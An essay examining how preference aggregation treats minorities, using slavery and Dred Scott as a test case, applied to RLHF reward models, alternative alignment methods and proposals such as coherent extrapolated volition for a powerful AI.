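Anyone who fixes rights before counting preferences has to say where those rights come from. Bentham dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts". The philosopher J. L. Mackie wanted to base morality on rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Hare replied in *Utility and Rights*, edited by Frey (1984), that such rights conflict, so something more basic has to settle the conflicts, which for him was equal concern for everyone. In his view, an impartial thinker would choose the set of rights that would best serve all people's interests if everybody accepted it, and people should then follow those rights firmly without recalculating each time.

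Hare also believed that living morally is generally in a person's own interest. Mackie had raised the case of a child born into a slave-owning aristocracy, who might do better by accepting the system. Hare answered that if reform were really possible, the society must already be unstable, and the child would probably gain from changing it. By the same reasoning, the masters' children in a stable society have little to gain from reform, so the argument does little to help the people enslaved there. Hare's appeal to equal concern is much more promising, but it requires counting the enslaved among the people who deserve concern, which the US Supreme Court refused to do in 1857.

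### Dred Scott

Dred Scott was an enslaved man from Missouri whose owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in Illinois and then at a fort in what is now Minnesota. Illinois was a free state, and the Missouri Compromise barred slavery at the fort. Scott sued for his freedom in 1846, arguing that living in those places had made him free. The Supreme Court ruled against him by seven to two in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in March 1857.

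Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Scott therefore had no right to sue in federal court. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in dissent that free Black men had been able to vote in five of the original states, so some of them had helped to ratify the Constitution. Taney also held that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories. He treated a slaveholder's slaves as property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids depriving any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law".

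The ruling did what defenders of rights want rights to do, placing an individual's claim beyond the reach of the majority in Congress that had passed the Missouri Compromise, but the claim it protected was a slaveholder's. An aggregator that takes existing rights as given has the same fault as a veto that starts from slavery. It would protect slaveholders' claims in any society whose law allows people to own others, however the free people voted.

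Opponents of slavery drew the opposite conclusion from the same words. The Republican platform of 1856 quoted the Fifth Amendment as a reason to keep slavery out of the territories, because slavery deprives people of liberty without due process. The two sides agreed that the right existed but disagreed about whether an enslaved man was a person who held it or someone else's property. A designer who tells an aggregator to respect "everyone's rights" still hasn't specified who counts as a person with rights.

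Scott became free in May 1857 because his new owner, Taylor Blow, chose to release him, not through any right of his own. Blow's father had once owned Scott.

To protect enslaved people, a right must belong to every person, and no property claim can be allowed to override it. The Thirteenth Amendment came close to establishing such a right in 1865. It banned slavery throughout the United States "except as a punishment for crime", and for decades afterwards Southern states used that exception to lease convicts, most of them Black, to plantations, mines and railways.

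## How AI trained on human preferences treats a minority

Training a chatbot involves combining the preferences of many people who disagree. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works much like a voting rule.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with people called annotators, who read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a score. They usually assume that the chance of an annotator choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, *r*:

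P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The *Bradley–Terry model* converts the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, and a gap of 1.9 gives 87 percent. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely. They then adjust the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared standard.

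Suppose the annotators are the community of 100, and they compare an answer in favour of slavery with one in favour of abolition. The proslavery answer gets 87 percent of the choices, so its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 87/13, or about 1.9. How often the chatbot gives that answer depends on how hard the developers push it towards high scores. If it gave each answer half the time before training, the standard formula puts the odds of the proslavery answer after training at (87/13)^*t*, where *t* is the strength of the push.

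| Strength of the push, *t* | Share of answers in favour of slavery |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.99% |

When *t* is 1, the chatbot sides with the 13 enslaved people 13 percent of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a model picks answers at random in the proportions its scores predict, people fare on average as they would if an annotator drawn at random for each question chose the answer. The minority loses this share when training pushes the model harder toward high-scoring answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when nothing limits that push, a group with even the smallest majority gets its preferred answer every time.

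### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by *Borda score*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an answer to a randomly chosen rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the answers with the highest Borda scores get the highest rewards.

If the reward model underestimates how often an answer wins, raising that answer's score improves the fit. At the best fit, therefore, every answer's predicted win rate matches its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by real win rate. This proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to score each answer separately, so real systems only approximate the result.

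The earlier choice between slavery, freedom with compensation for the owners, and freedom without compensation shows how this affects a minority. Free people rank the three in that order. Enslaved people rank slavery last and have no preference between the two kinds of freedom, so they choose between those two at random.

| Option | Wins against slavery | Wins against compensated freedom | Wins against uncompensated freedom | Borda score |
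|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | – | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Compensated freedom | 13% | – | 93.5% | 53% |
| Uncompensated freedom | 13% | 6.5% | – | 10% |

Slavery wins easily when people only compare the options, because a comparison records that the free people liked slavery more but not how much more. When everybody scored these options from 0 to 1, compensated freedom won, because the free people liked it nearly as much as slavery.

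Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour compromises over answers that divide people. This generally helps minorities, but here the obvious compromise, compensated freedom, still loses by a wide margin.

Under the Borda count, adding near-copies of one option can also change which of the others wins. This weakness matters more for chatbots than for elections because chatbots produce many paraphrases. A minority's freedom should not depend on the number of paraphrases in the sample, as it does in the following example. Slavery wins if the annotators see 11 differently worded versions of uncompensated freedom, but with 12, the score of compensated freedom rises to 87.3 percent and it overtakes slavery.

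Some developers reduce each comparison to its majority answer before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Slavery wins all of its contests, so it would stay in first place however many paraphrases were added.

### Where intensity disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, government grants for students from poorer families. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. As a result, some poorer students never learn how they could afford college, while richer students gain a little convenience.

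A more representative group of users would help only if it included enough poor students to change the result, because a click from someone who needs the grant counts the same as a click from someone who finds it boring.

Comparisons carry some information about intensity, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes each person's choices, and an enslaved person's preference is ten times as strong as a free person's. If free people care so little that they choose the proslavery answer only 52.5 percent of the time, enslaved people choose abolition 73 percent of the time. Abolition then gets 50.8 percent of all choices and wins.

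That works only while the free people are close to indifferent. The proslavery answer wins once they choose it more than about 56 percent of the time. If they choose it 73 percent of the time, it gets nearly 64 percent of all choices, even though the enslaved almost never choose it. Nobody can choose abolition more than 100 percent of the time, so beyond a certain point a stronger wish for freedom makes no difference.

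### Falling short of the best average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average welfare this loses. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average welfare any model could achieve to the average the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average.

Suppose that in the community of 100, abolition is worth 1 to each of the 13 enslaved people, slavery is worth 0.1 to each of the 87 free people, and everything else is worth zero. Abolition is then worth 13 in total and slavery 8.7, so a model that chooses slavery has a ratio of 13/8.7, or about 1.5.

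The worst case depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the option they like better. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below the following bound if it sees only one comparison from each person:

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

When β is 1, the bound is 1.08, so the best method can guarantee about 93% of the achievable average. When β is 10, the bound is 5, and the guarantee falls to a fifth. The bound rises with β because a higher β means people choose more reliably, and more reliable choices reveal less about how much they care.

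*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) reaches this bound. It uses no reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF has higher distortion, at least about β, and the penalty for drifting from the original model can make that distortion grow exponentially.

Later work strengthens the case for RLHF as a way to please people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. If the two match and the developers cap extreme rewards, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best method.

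It is a much weaker defence where minorities are concerned. When β is 10, free people in the community of 100 choose the proslavery answer 73 percent of the time, so NLHF chooses slavery, with a ratio of 1.5, well below the bound of 5. A method with an optimal guarantee about the average can therefore still enslave 13 people. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If every free person had half a unit more under both options, the same choice would have a ratio of only 1.08.

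### Averaging people's principles

Another approach is to learn each person's principles and average them. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The method converts each person's answers into a *preference vector*, a list of weights on features such as the number of people saved or their ages, and the car follows the average of these vectors.

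Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study this method with two groups whose members agree among themselves. One can picture each group's vector as an arrow of fixed length. The wider the angle θ between the arrows, the more cases the groups dispute. If the minority is a share α of the population, the average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

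tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputed cases, provided the cases are spread evenly over all directions.

If a minority of 30 percent holds views at right angles to the majority's, the formula gives an angle φ of 23.2 degrees, so the minority wins 25.8 percent of disputes. If its views are nearly opposed to the majority's, at 170 degrees, the average arrow moves only 7.3 degrees away from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 4.3 percent. A group as small as the 13 wins an even smaller share.

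| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 13% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 25.8% | 9.4% |
| 120° | 21.1% | 6.6% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 170° | 4.3% | 1.0% |

These figures fit the paper's general finding that a minority wins less than its proportional share, and that its share shrinks as the groups disagree more.

People may also misreport their principles. In the right-angle case, the majority can report a view 25.4 degrees away from its real one, on the side away from the minority. The average then equals the majority's real view, so the minority loses every dispute, and it cannot improve its position by changing its own report.

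Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its own. The theorem therefore implies that the minority at right angles loses every dispute. It does not apply to the nearly opposed minority at 170 degrees, because stable pairs stop existing above about 155 degrees for a 30 percent minority. Above that angle, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's.

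A majority would have to be well organised to do this, and real populations don't divide into two uniform groups. But the figures are worrying even when everyone reports their preferences honestly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking one person at random and following their view removes the reason to lie. This method also gives a minority its proportional share of decisions, but they prove that it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The loss is greatest when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposing one, as was the case with slavery.

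They did not find that pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where the loss was limited. This is only mildly reassuring, because the people in those studies were mostly judging what should happen to others, and none had their own freedom at stake.

### Training for the worst-off group

Several proposed fixes treat groups separately. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes fitting one reward model for each group and training the chatbot to maximize the lowest group's expected reward. This resembles leximin, and it seems to be what the enslaved need.

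Picking the option with the highest minimum score requires comparing score levels across groups, but annotators' choices reveal only the gaps between each group's scores. Suppose free people score slavery 1 and abolition 0, while enslaved people score slavery 0 and abolition 10. The lowest score is 0 under both options, so they tie. Adding 1 to both of the free people's scores changes nothing about their choices, but abolition now wins because its lowest score is 1. Adding 2 to both of the enslaved people's scores instead makes slavery win, since the lowest score is then 1 under slavery and 0 under abolition. The designer has to decide where each group's scale starts, because annotators' choices don't determine it.

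Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a rule that maximises total welfare but rejects any outcome that leaves somebody below a set level, or *welfare floor*. They measure each person's welfare relative to what that person would get from a model that picks between options at random. They tested the rule on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without a floor, some of these people did worse than they would have done under random choice. Adding a floor kept everyone at or above it, but average welfare dropped as the researchers raised it. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

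In the community of 100, a floor set at the random-choice level would produce a coin toss, because any higher chance of slavery would put the enslaved below the floor and any lower chance would put the free below it. If each enslaved person loses five units and the floor is half a unit lower, the rule produces a 60 percent chance of slavery. The coin toss acts as a starting point here, much as slavery did in the bargaining cases, and it is bad for the same reason, because it treats an even chance of being enslaved as a fair baseline.

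### Proportional influence and separate models

Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite answer to appear in proportion to the group's size. With two options, the percentages in the comparison data already give those sizes, so nobody has to label annotators by group. This seems a good rule for questions of taste, or for political topics on which a chatbot should not always take one side. Applied to slavery, the rule gives an 87 percent chance of keeping slavery. Winning 13 percent of many small decisions gives a minority some influence, but with only a single 13 percent chance of freedom, it will probably stay enslaved.

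The remaining option is to give different people different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that combining preferences always involves a choice of values, and that models often mispredict what minority annotators want even when they predict the majority's preferences well.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that adjusts its answers to the groups each user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so a user can be both a parent and a coffee expert. They aim to serve every group about as well as the best single mix of answers for that group would.

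They tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison from each. For the worst-served group, the best achievable welfare averaged 1.08 times what the new method delivered, compared with 1.28 times for NLHF. Picking coffees at random gave 1.12, so NLHF, which learns from the whole population's preferences, served that group worse than random choice did. In a second test, a language model playing different characters rated six answers to why the sky is blue, and the ratios were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for NLHF.

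Personalising AI works well for preferences about coffee, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. But slavery is a single outcome that everybody has to live with. A personalised assistant could help an owner track down a runaway and help the runaway hide, and each of them might rate it highly. They would still be in conflict, and whoever had more power would probably win.

| Method | Result in the community of 100 | What it needs to know about groups |
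|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Slavery, usually or always | Nothing |
| Training for the worst-off group | Depends on where each group's scale starts | A separate reward for each group |
| Welfare floor | Depends on the floor | Each person's or group's preferences |
| Proportional influence | 87% chance of slavery | The size of each group |
| Separate answers | No common decision | Each user's groups, in training and in use |

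### When the minority gives no feedback

All of these repairs fail if the data leave out enslaved people, and slaveholders would have been unlikely to let them rate answers about abolition. A reward model for a group needs comparisons from that group, and a proportional rule gives no influence to a group whose recorded share is zero.

Small groups can also be left out by chance. A random sample of 40 people from Delaware in 1860 would have included no enslaved people about half the time. In the analysis by Brodkey and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy rises as a group's share of the population falls. A group that makes up 1.6 percent of the population, as enslaved people did in Delaware, needs about eight times as many comparisons overall as a group that makes up 13 percent.

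*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a representative set of annotators, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which may give small groups more influence than their share of the population. Which is better depends on what the annotators are for. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, a few more enslaved annotators would be very valuable, since they know things about slavery that the other 87 don't. If they act as a miniature legislature, giving one group extra seats needs a separate justification. If they merely apply the designers' views to more cases, it hardly matters who they are.

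A designer may not know which groups to look for. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on data that mixed two sets of comparisons. Annotators had judged answers by helpfulness in one set and by harmlessness in the other. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which set each comparison came from. This could warn a designer that 13 of the 100 disagree with the rest, but it cannot detect disagreement from people who were never asked.

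Labels can also be dangerous, because a system that records who is enslaved and what each of them wants could help an owner find out who is planning to escape.

### Whether people prefer a sum or a product

The choice between rules might itself seem a matter for public opinion. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. Each proposal would improve local health care, for instance by cutting the cost of a visit. In most of the possible scenarios, the utilitarian sum and the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' gains, pick the same proposal, so the researchers concentrated on those where they differ. For example, the groups' gains might be:

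| Proposal | Gains of the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum but leaves one group with almost nothing. The third gives everybody the same and has the highest product. When the two rules led to different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the highest product. Language models that took the same test, including GPT-4, differed from people in important ways.

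The experiment is good evidence that adding up gains is not a neutral default, though many researchers treat it as one. It is weaker evidence about slavery, because every proposal benefited everyone and the groups were the same size, whereas in the community of 100, one option inflicts a terrible loss on the smaller group.

Weighting the product by group size also brings back some of the sum's problems. Multiplying everyone's well-being gives the same ranking as adding up the logarithms of each person's well-being. That rule rejected slavery in the community of 100 but not in Delaware, where enslaved people were a much smaller minority.

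### Written rules

AI companies also write down how their models should behave. In early 2026, neither Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models nor OpenAI's Model Spec told a model to add up people's preferences or obey a majority. Both combined a few absolute prohibitions with more extensive guidance that the model had to interpret and weigh. The prohibitions work like rights that a designer fixes before counting anyone's preferences, since no amount of user demand is supposed to override them.

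Somebody still has to choose the rules. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution itself comes from combining people's views about principles, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict. Baum and Slavkovik would call this relocating the moral decision. In this case the move is an improvement, because outsiders can read a published prohibition and object to it, but would find it very hard to see the weight that a reward model gives to 13 annotators out of 100.

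Training can also undermine a written rule. If developers teach the rule to a model through annotators' comparisons, and most of those annotators prefer answers that break it, the reward model will score those answers higher.

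## Proposals for a powerful AI that acts on everyone's wishes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a plan for a very powerful AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. A company can retrain a chatbot that treats a minority badly, but people might have no way to overrule an AI this powerful. A minority's safety would therefore depend on how the AI combined everyone's extrapolated wishes.

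### A strong "no" from a minority

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on what he called coherence, which he wrote is "not a simple question of a majority vote". Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people object, though an objection counts for less if it is "muddled", meaning self-contradictory. In his example, a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent.

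That is a ratio of six to one, close to the seven free people for each enslaved person in the United States in 1860. Many free people probably cared only mildly about slavery. If Douglass was right that every man knows slavery is wrong for him, their support for it was arguably also muddled. CEV therefore looks promising for the enslaved. But Yudkowsky gave no formula for the strength of a wish, so a designer would still have to decide how much more an enslaved person's wish counts than a free neighbour's.

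Yudkowsky also thought it should be easier to stop the AI from acting than to get it to act. Whether this would have helped enslaved people in 1860 depends on what counts as acting. If abolishing slavery counts as acting, slaveholders have the advantage because they are the ones objecting. If someone asks the AI to hunt runaways, the enslaved have the advantage and the AI refuses, but sheriffs and patrols keep hunting them without its help. Slavery ends only if the AI also treats other people's use of force against the enslaved as something it should prevent.

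He proposed that a "no", which rules out a narrow range of futures, should take less agreement than a "yes", which steers humanity into such a range. Banning the ownership of people leaves almost every other future open, so abolition seems to be a "no". A slaveholder would answer that abolition forces the South into one future. The first description is better, because slavery fixes one person's place in another's service while abolition leaves both free to do many things, but the AI's designer would have to build that description in.

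If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to suspend itself or shut down. He called this failing safely, but shutting down in 1860 would have left four million people enslaved.

Later in the same essay he gave these rules a lesser role, because he had come to see CEV as a first step whose main job is to work out what process people would prefer to it. He therefore thought that people whose view won strongly enough should be able to rewrite the process entirely. Otherwise, people might never get rid of a rule requiring compromise, because removing it would itself require compromise. This is a sensible precaution against bad rules, but it would also let a majority remove the extra weight given to a strongly opposed minority.

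### The tyranny of the extrapolated majority

Yudkowsky asked why the AI should not follow each person's own wishes, instead of risking a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He answered that a collective process can decide to give power to individuals, but separate individuals cannot redesign the rules that govern how they affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. The programmers would also have to define an individual correctly on the first attempt. For example, an infant's extrapolated wishes might not include growing into an ordinary adult, and Yudkowsky suspected that 95 percent of people would want to overrule the infant.

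This is a good argument about infants but a much weaker one about enslaved adults, who can say what they want, and whose owners also claimed that they needed someone to decide for them. A collective process may or may not give individuals power. For an enslaved person, the risk of being stuck with too much individual freedom is far smaller than the risk of staying enslaved.

He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome in advance and could stop the AI. A judge from America in 1800 might have stopped the AI because it was about to abolish slavery.

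Yudkowsky's later notes on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, give a more reassuring argument about animals. He thought that once a superintelligence exists, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to a slaveholder who wants only cheap cotton, since the AI could presumably grow it without forced labour, but not to one who wants to be a master.

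The page also recommends that the AI leave a matter alone when people's wishes about it don't cohere. Yudkowsky's example is pizza toppings, which people can then choose for themselves. If wishes about slavery didn't cohere, the same policy would let slaveholders decide for everyone.

### A majority with nothing to fear

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) examines several exact rules that such an AI might use. Cederborg assumes the AI knows perfectly what each person would want, so any bad result comes from the rule itself.

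His first case is an AI that always picks an option if it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. The AI would do it, because the rule ignores how strongly people feel. Letting the AI choose among lotteries over the options does not help, because the winning lottery always gives the majority what it wants.

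The vote of 87 to 13 has the same flaw. Cederborg adds that in ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares about persecuting a minority will not risk a civil war over it, but a powerful AI could carry out the persecution without any risk or sacrifice by the majority. American slaveholders had to pay for patrols, lost workers who escaped and feared revolts. These burdens gave enslaved people some bargaining power, which they would lose if an AI enforced slavery at no expense or risk to slaveholders.

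### One man with one acceptable outcome

The second case is an AI that rescales everyone's preferences to the same variance before adding them up. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who gives the highest possible score to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others. If there are *N* options, rescaling Bob's scores to a variance of 1 puts this gap between his favourite and the rest:

*N* / √(*N* − 1) ≈ √*N*

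Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half equally has a gap of only 2. In a community of 100, Bob therefore outweighs the other 99 once there are about 39,200 options, even if they all rate his favourite as bad as possible. To outweigh eight billion people, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. That is not many for an AI choosing how to reorganise the world or, as in Cederborg's example, which AI to build as its successor.

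This rule rewards people for being inflexible. A planter who will accept nothing except his plantation exactly as it was gets far more influence than an enslaved woman who would be glad of any of a million different free lives. Perhaps nobody is as extreme as Bob, but anyone who resembles him gains influence in the same way.

### Bargaining under the threat of a random vote

The third case is the *parliamentary* version of CEV. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if the AI will settle the vote by drawing one ballot at random, although it will not. This gives minorities some power. The 51 percent would drop their plan at once, since they would face a 49 percent chance of getting the other side's choice.

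The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the parliament for a different purpose, to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Cederborg points out that one moral theory rarely calls for harming another, but some people want to hurt others, and the random ballot gives those people extra power. The worse the harm they want to inflict, the more the other delegates will concede to stop them voting for it.

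In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting this criticism. He supposed that 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad for its victims as the best outcome is good. If everyone else agrees on the best outcome, which is worth 1 unit to each of them, a random ballot is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The other 99 percent would do better to accept an outcome worth nothing to them, so the 1 percent can take everything. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the negotiation from a random ballot.

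The same thing can happen in the community of 100. Suppose freedom is worth 10 units to each enslaved person and slavery as it stands is worth 0. A random ballot gives them a 13 percent chance of freedom, worth 1.3 units, so the free people have to offer them at least that much. Now suppose that seven of the free people want to torture the enslaved, which would be worth −100 units to each victim. The random ballot is then worth 1.3 − 7 = −5.7 units, and the enslaved would accept conditions considerably worse than their current slavery. A slaveholder would gain nothing by pretending to be cruel, because the delegates act on what people really want.

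### A rule of harming nobody

The fourth case comes from a proposal by Davidad, an AI researcher, to keep the random ballot but let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which make nobody worse off than if no superintelligence existed. Nobody could then threaten anyone with hell. Cederborg objects that in a population of billions, anything the AI did would make someone worse off by that person's own standards, so the delegates would have no options they could vote for.

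A reader replied with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and the AI can make 20 more. The fanatic likes having cake, dislikes the heretics having any and wants them tortured. The AI can make everyone better off without torturing anyone by giving the fanatic 11 more cakes and each heretic one more. The fanatic still comes out two cakes ahead after counting the heretics' nine new cakes as a loss.

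Cederborg answered that some people would not accept any compensation. He described a man who thinks that any AI with power over the world has a duty to punish heretics. The man would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, and no amount of cake would change his mind. One man like this and one heretic who refuses to be punished are enough to rule out every action.

The reader thought there was about a 20 percent chance that such people would leave the AI with no permitted action, and suggested comparing each action with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Cederborg replied that someone else might not consider an inactive AI a moral agent, and so would prefer it to stay idle. The reader then proposed ignoring any wish for another person to suffer. Cederborg argued that this would not be enough either, because two people who wish nobody harm could still make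 incompatible demands about how the AI must treat a sacred place.

He is probably right about the strict rule, since it gives everyone on earth a veto over anything they care about. In 1860, a single slaveholder who would not accept abolition for any compensation could have vetoed it.

### Influence over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thinks these rules share a deeper fault. Each lets the AI adopt preferences about a person while giving that person almost no say in which ones it adopts. He proposes giving everyone meaningful influence over how the AI adopts preferences about them.

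He argues that an AI with this feature no longer does what a group wants. Suppose that Dave likes cracking his knuckles and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else and have no views about personal autonomy. A designer has to choose between an AI that does what the group wants, which will change Dave, and one that gives Dave a say over preferences about him, which will leave him alone.

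Cederborg left the exact rule open, but he had earlier suggested one version, in which the AI would count a preference about Dave only if that preference expresses concern for Dave's well-being or Dave approves of counting it.

Consider a slaveholder who wants a particular man to pick his cotton. That preference refers to the man, who does not approve, so the AI ignores it. It would do so no matter how many slaveholders there were or how strongly they felt. The rule also handles abolitionists better than Dworkin's filter, which discarded every preference about how other people fare. An enslaved mother's wish for her son to be free counts under this rule because her son approves of it.

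However, a slaveholder who sincerely believes that slavery is good for the man he enslaves is expressing concern for that man's well-being, so the slaveholder's preference would count. Many defenders of slavery talked this way. The designer can prevent this by always requiring the affected adult's approval and keeping the exception for infants and others who cannot give it.

A harder problem is that slavery is a relationship, so preferences about it refer to both people. The slaveholder can say that his wish to remain a planter with a full workforce is a preference about himself. He can also say that the enslaved man's wish to leave is partly about the slaveholder, who doesn't approve of it. To reject this, the AI needs a rule that the man's body and labour are his own concern, whatever they are worth to somebody else. Gauthier needed the same right before bargaining could begin. Cederborg's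 remedy protects the enslaved only if the AI has this rule, because otherwise each person can claim a veto over the other.

The rule would also have to cover people who do not exist yet. If it protected only people alive when the AI starts work, a slaveholder could agree to free everyone he owns and then ask the AI to create new slaves for him.

Cederborg calls his remedy necessary for safety but not sufficient, which seems right for a minority that other people want to exploit. He is less convincing when he claims more generally that, without such influence, an ordinary person has no reason to expect the AI to help rather than hurt him. Most people wish most strangers mildly well, which is some reason to expect help. An enslaved person in 1860 would have had much less reason, because millions of people profited from keeping him enslaved.

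Another reader, Seth Herd, doubted that anyone would build an AI of this kind first. He expected developers to build AI that follows instructions, partly because they would rather serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg agreed that this might happen but said whoever controlled an obedient AI might later use it to build one that acts on humanity's combined wishes. The people in control could not leave the choice of rule to the obedient AI, because somebody would first have to tell it how to settle disagreements about which rule to choose.

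### Idealised advisers who still disagree

An AI might avoid these problems by asking people for their moral judgments and ignoring what they want for themselves. Several philosophers have held that moral facts are whatever a group of rational, well-informed and impartial advisers would prefer. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asked what follows if the advisers still disagree.

If they all end up with the same complete ranking, there is nothing to combine. Some philosophers expect this, most prominently Michael Smith. If any pattern of disagreement is possible, Adler shows that only one rule for ranking three or more options meets the following conditions:

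- If every adviser prefers one option to another, it is better.
- If every adviser thinks one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good.
- Every adviser counts equally.
- The comparison between two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two.

Adler requires a ranking without cycles. This excludes majority rule because, as Condorcet found, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The remaining rule is unanimity. Under it, if even one adviser prefers slavery and another prefers abolition, neither option ranks as better than the other. One adviser could therefore prevent slavery from being ranked as worse, even if the other ninety-nine condemned it.

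Majority rule becomes possible again if the advisers can disagree only in limited ways. But if the same pattern of rankings must also give the same verdict whatever the options are about, adding one more mild condition again rules out everything except unanimity. A designer could drop some of these conditions and use how strongly the advisers feel, but would then have to compare the strength of different advisers' feelings.

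Impartiality makes this less alarming. A planter who wants slavery because it pays him is not an impartial adviser, so his preference does not enter the ranking. The dissenter would have to be someone like the warrior who sincerely accepts that he would be enslaved if he lost a battle. There were surely far fewer such people in 1860 than people who profited from slavery, but one is enough to prevent unanimity.

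### How much disagreement better information would remove

Yudkowsky's best hope is that extrapolation would end most of the conflict before the AI had to apply any rule. Some support for slavery rested on factual mistakes, such as Fitzhugh's belief that slaves lived better than free workers, or Cartwright's belief that running away was a disease. People who knew more would give up these beliefs. CEV would also extrapolate how people influence one another, so free people would hear what enslaved people would say when no overseer was listening.

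Hatred might fade too. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It concludes that Fred does not, on reflection, want Steve dead. Many Americans who professed Christian charity or the equality of all men might have changed their minds about slavery in the same way.

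Knowledge is less likely to change self-interest. The slaveholder who wants only cheap cotton already knows how his cotton is grown. History also gives some reason to doubt that knowing what slavery is like makes people reject it. The Roman freedmen who bought slaves and the Maroon leaders who agreed to return runaways had this knowledge, which free people most obviously lacked, and they still accepted slavery for others. They do not refute Yudkowsky, because they had not thought as long or grown up as far together as his extrapolation requires.

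Moral convictions may be even harder to change. The reader who debated Cederborg saw only about a 20 percent chance that the fanatic's beliefs would not survive extrapolation. Cederborg thought they would probably survive because they are so simple. The fanatic's view that an AI that spares heretics is wicked does not rest on facts, so new facts give him no reason to revise it. Some slaveholders might likewise have kept believing that Black people must never rank equally with white people, even after giving up every false claim they once used to defend that belief.

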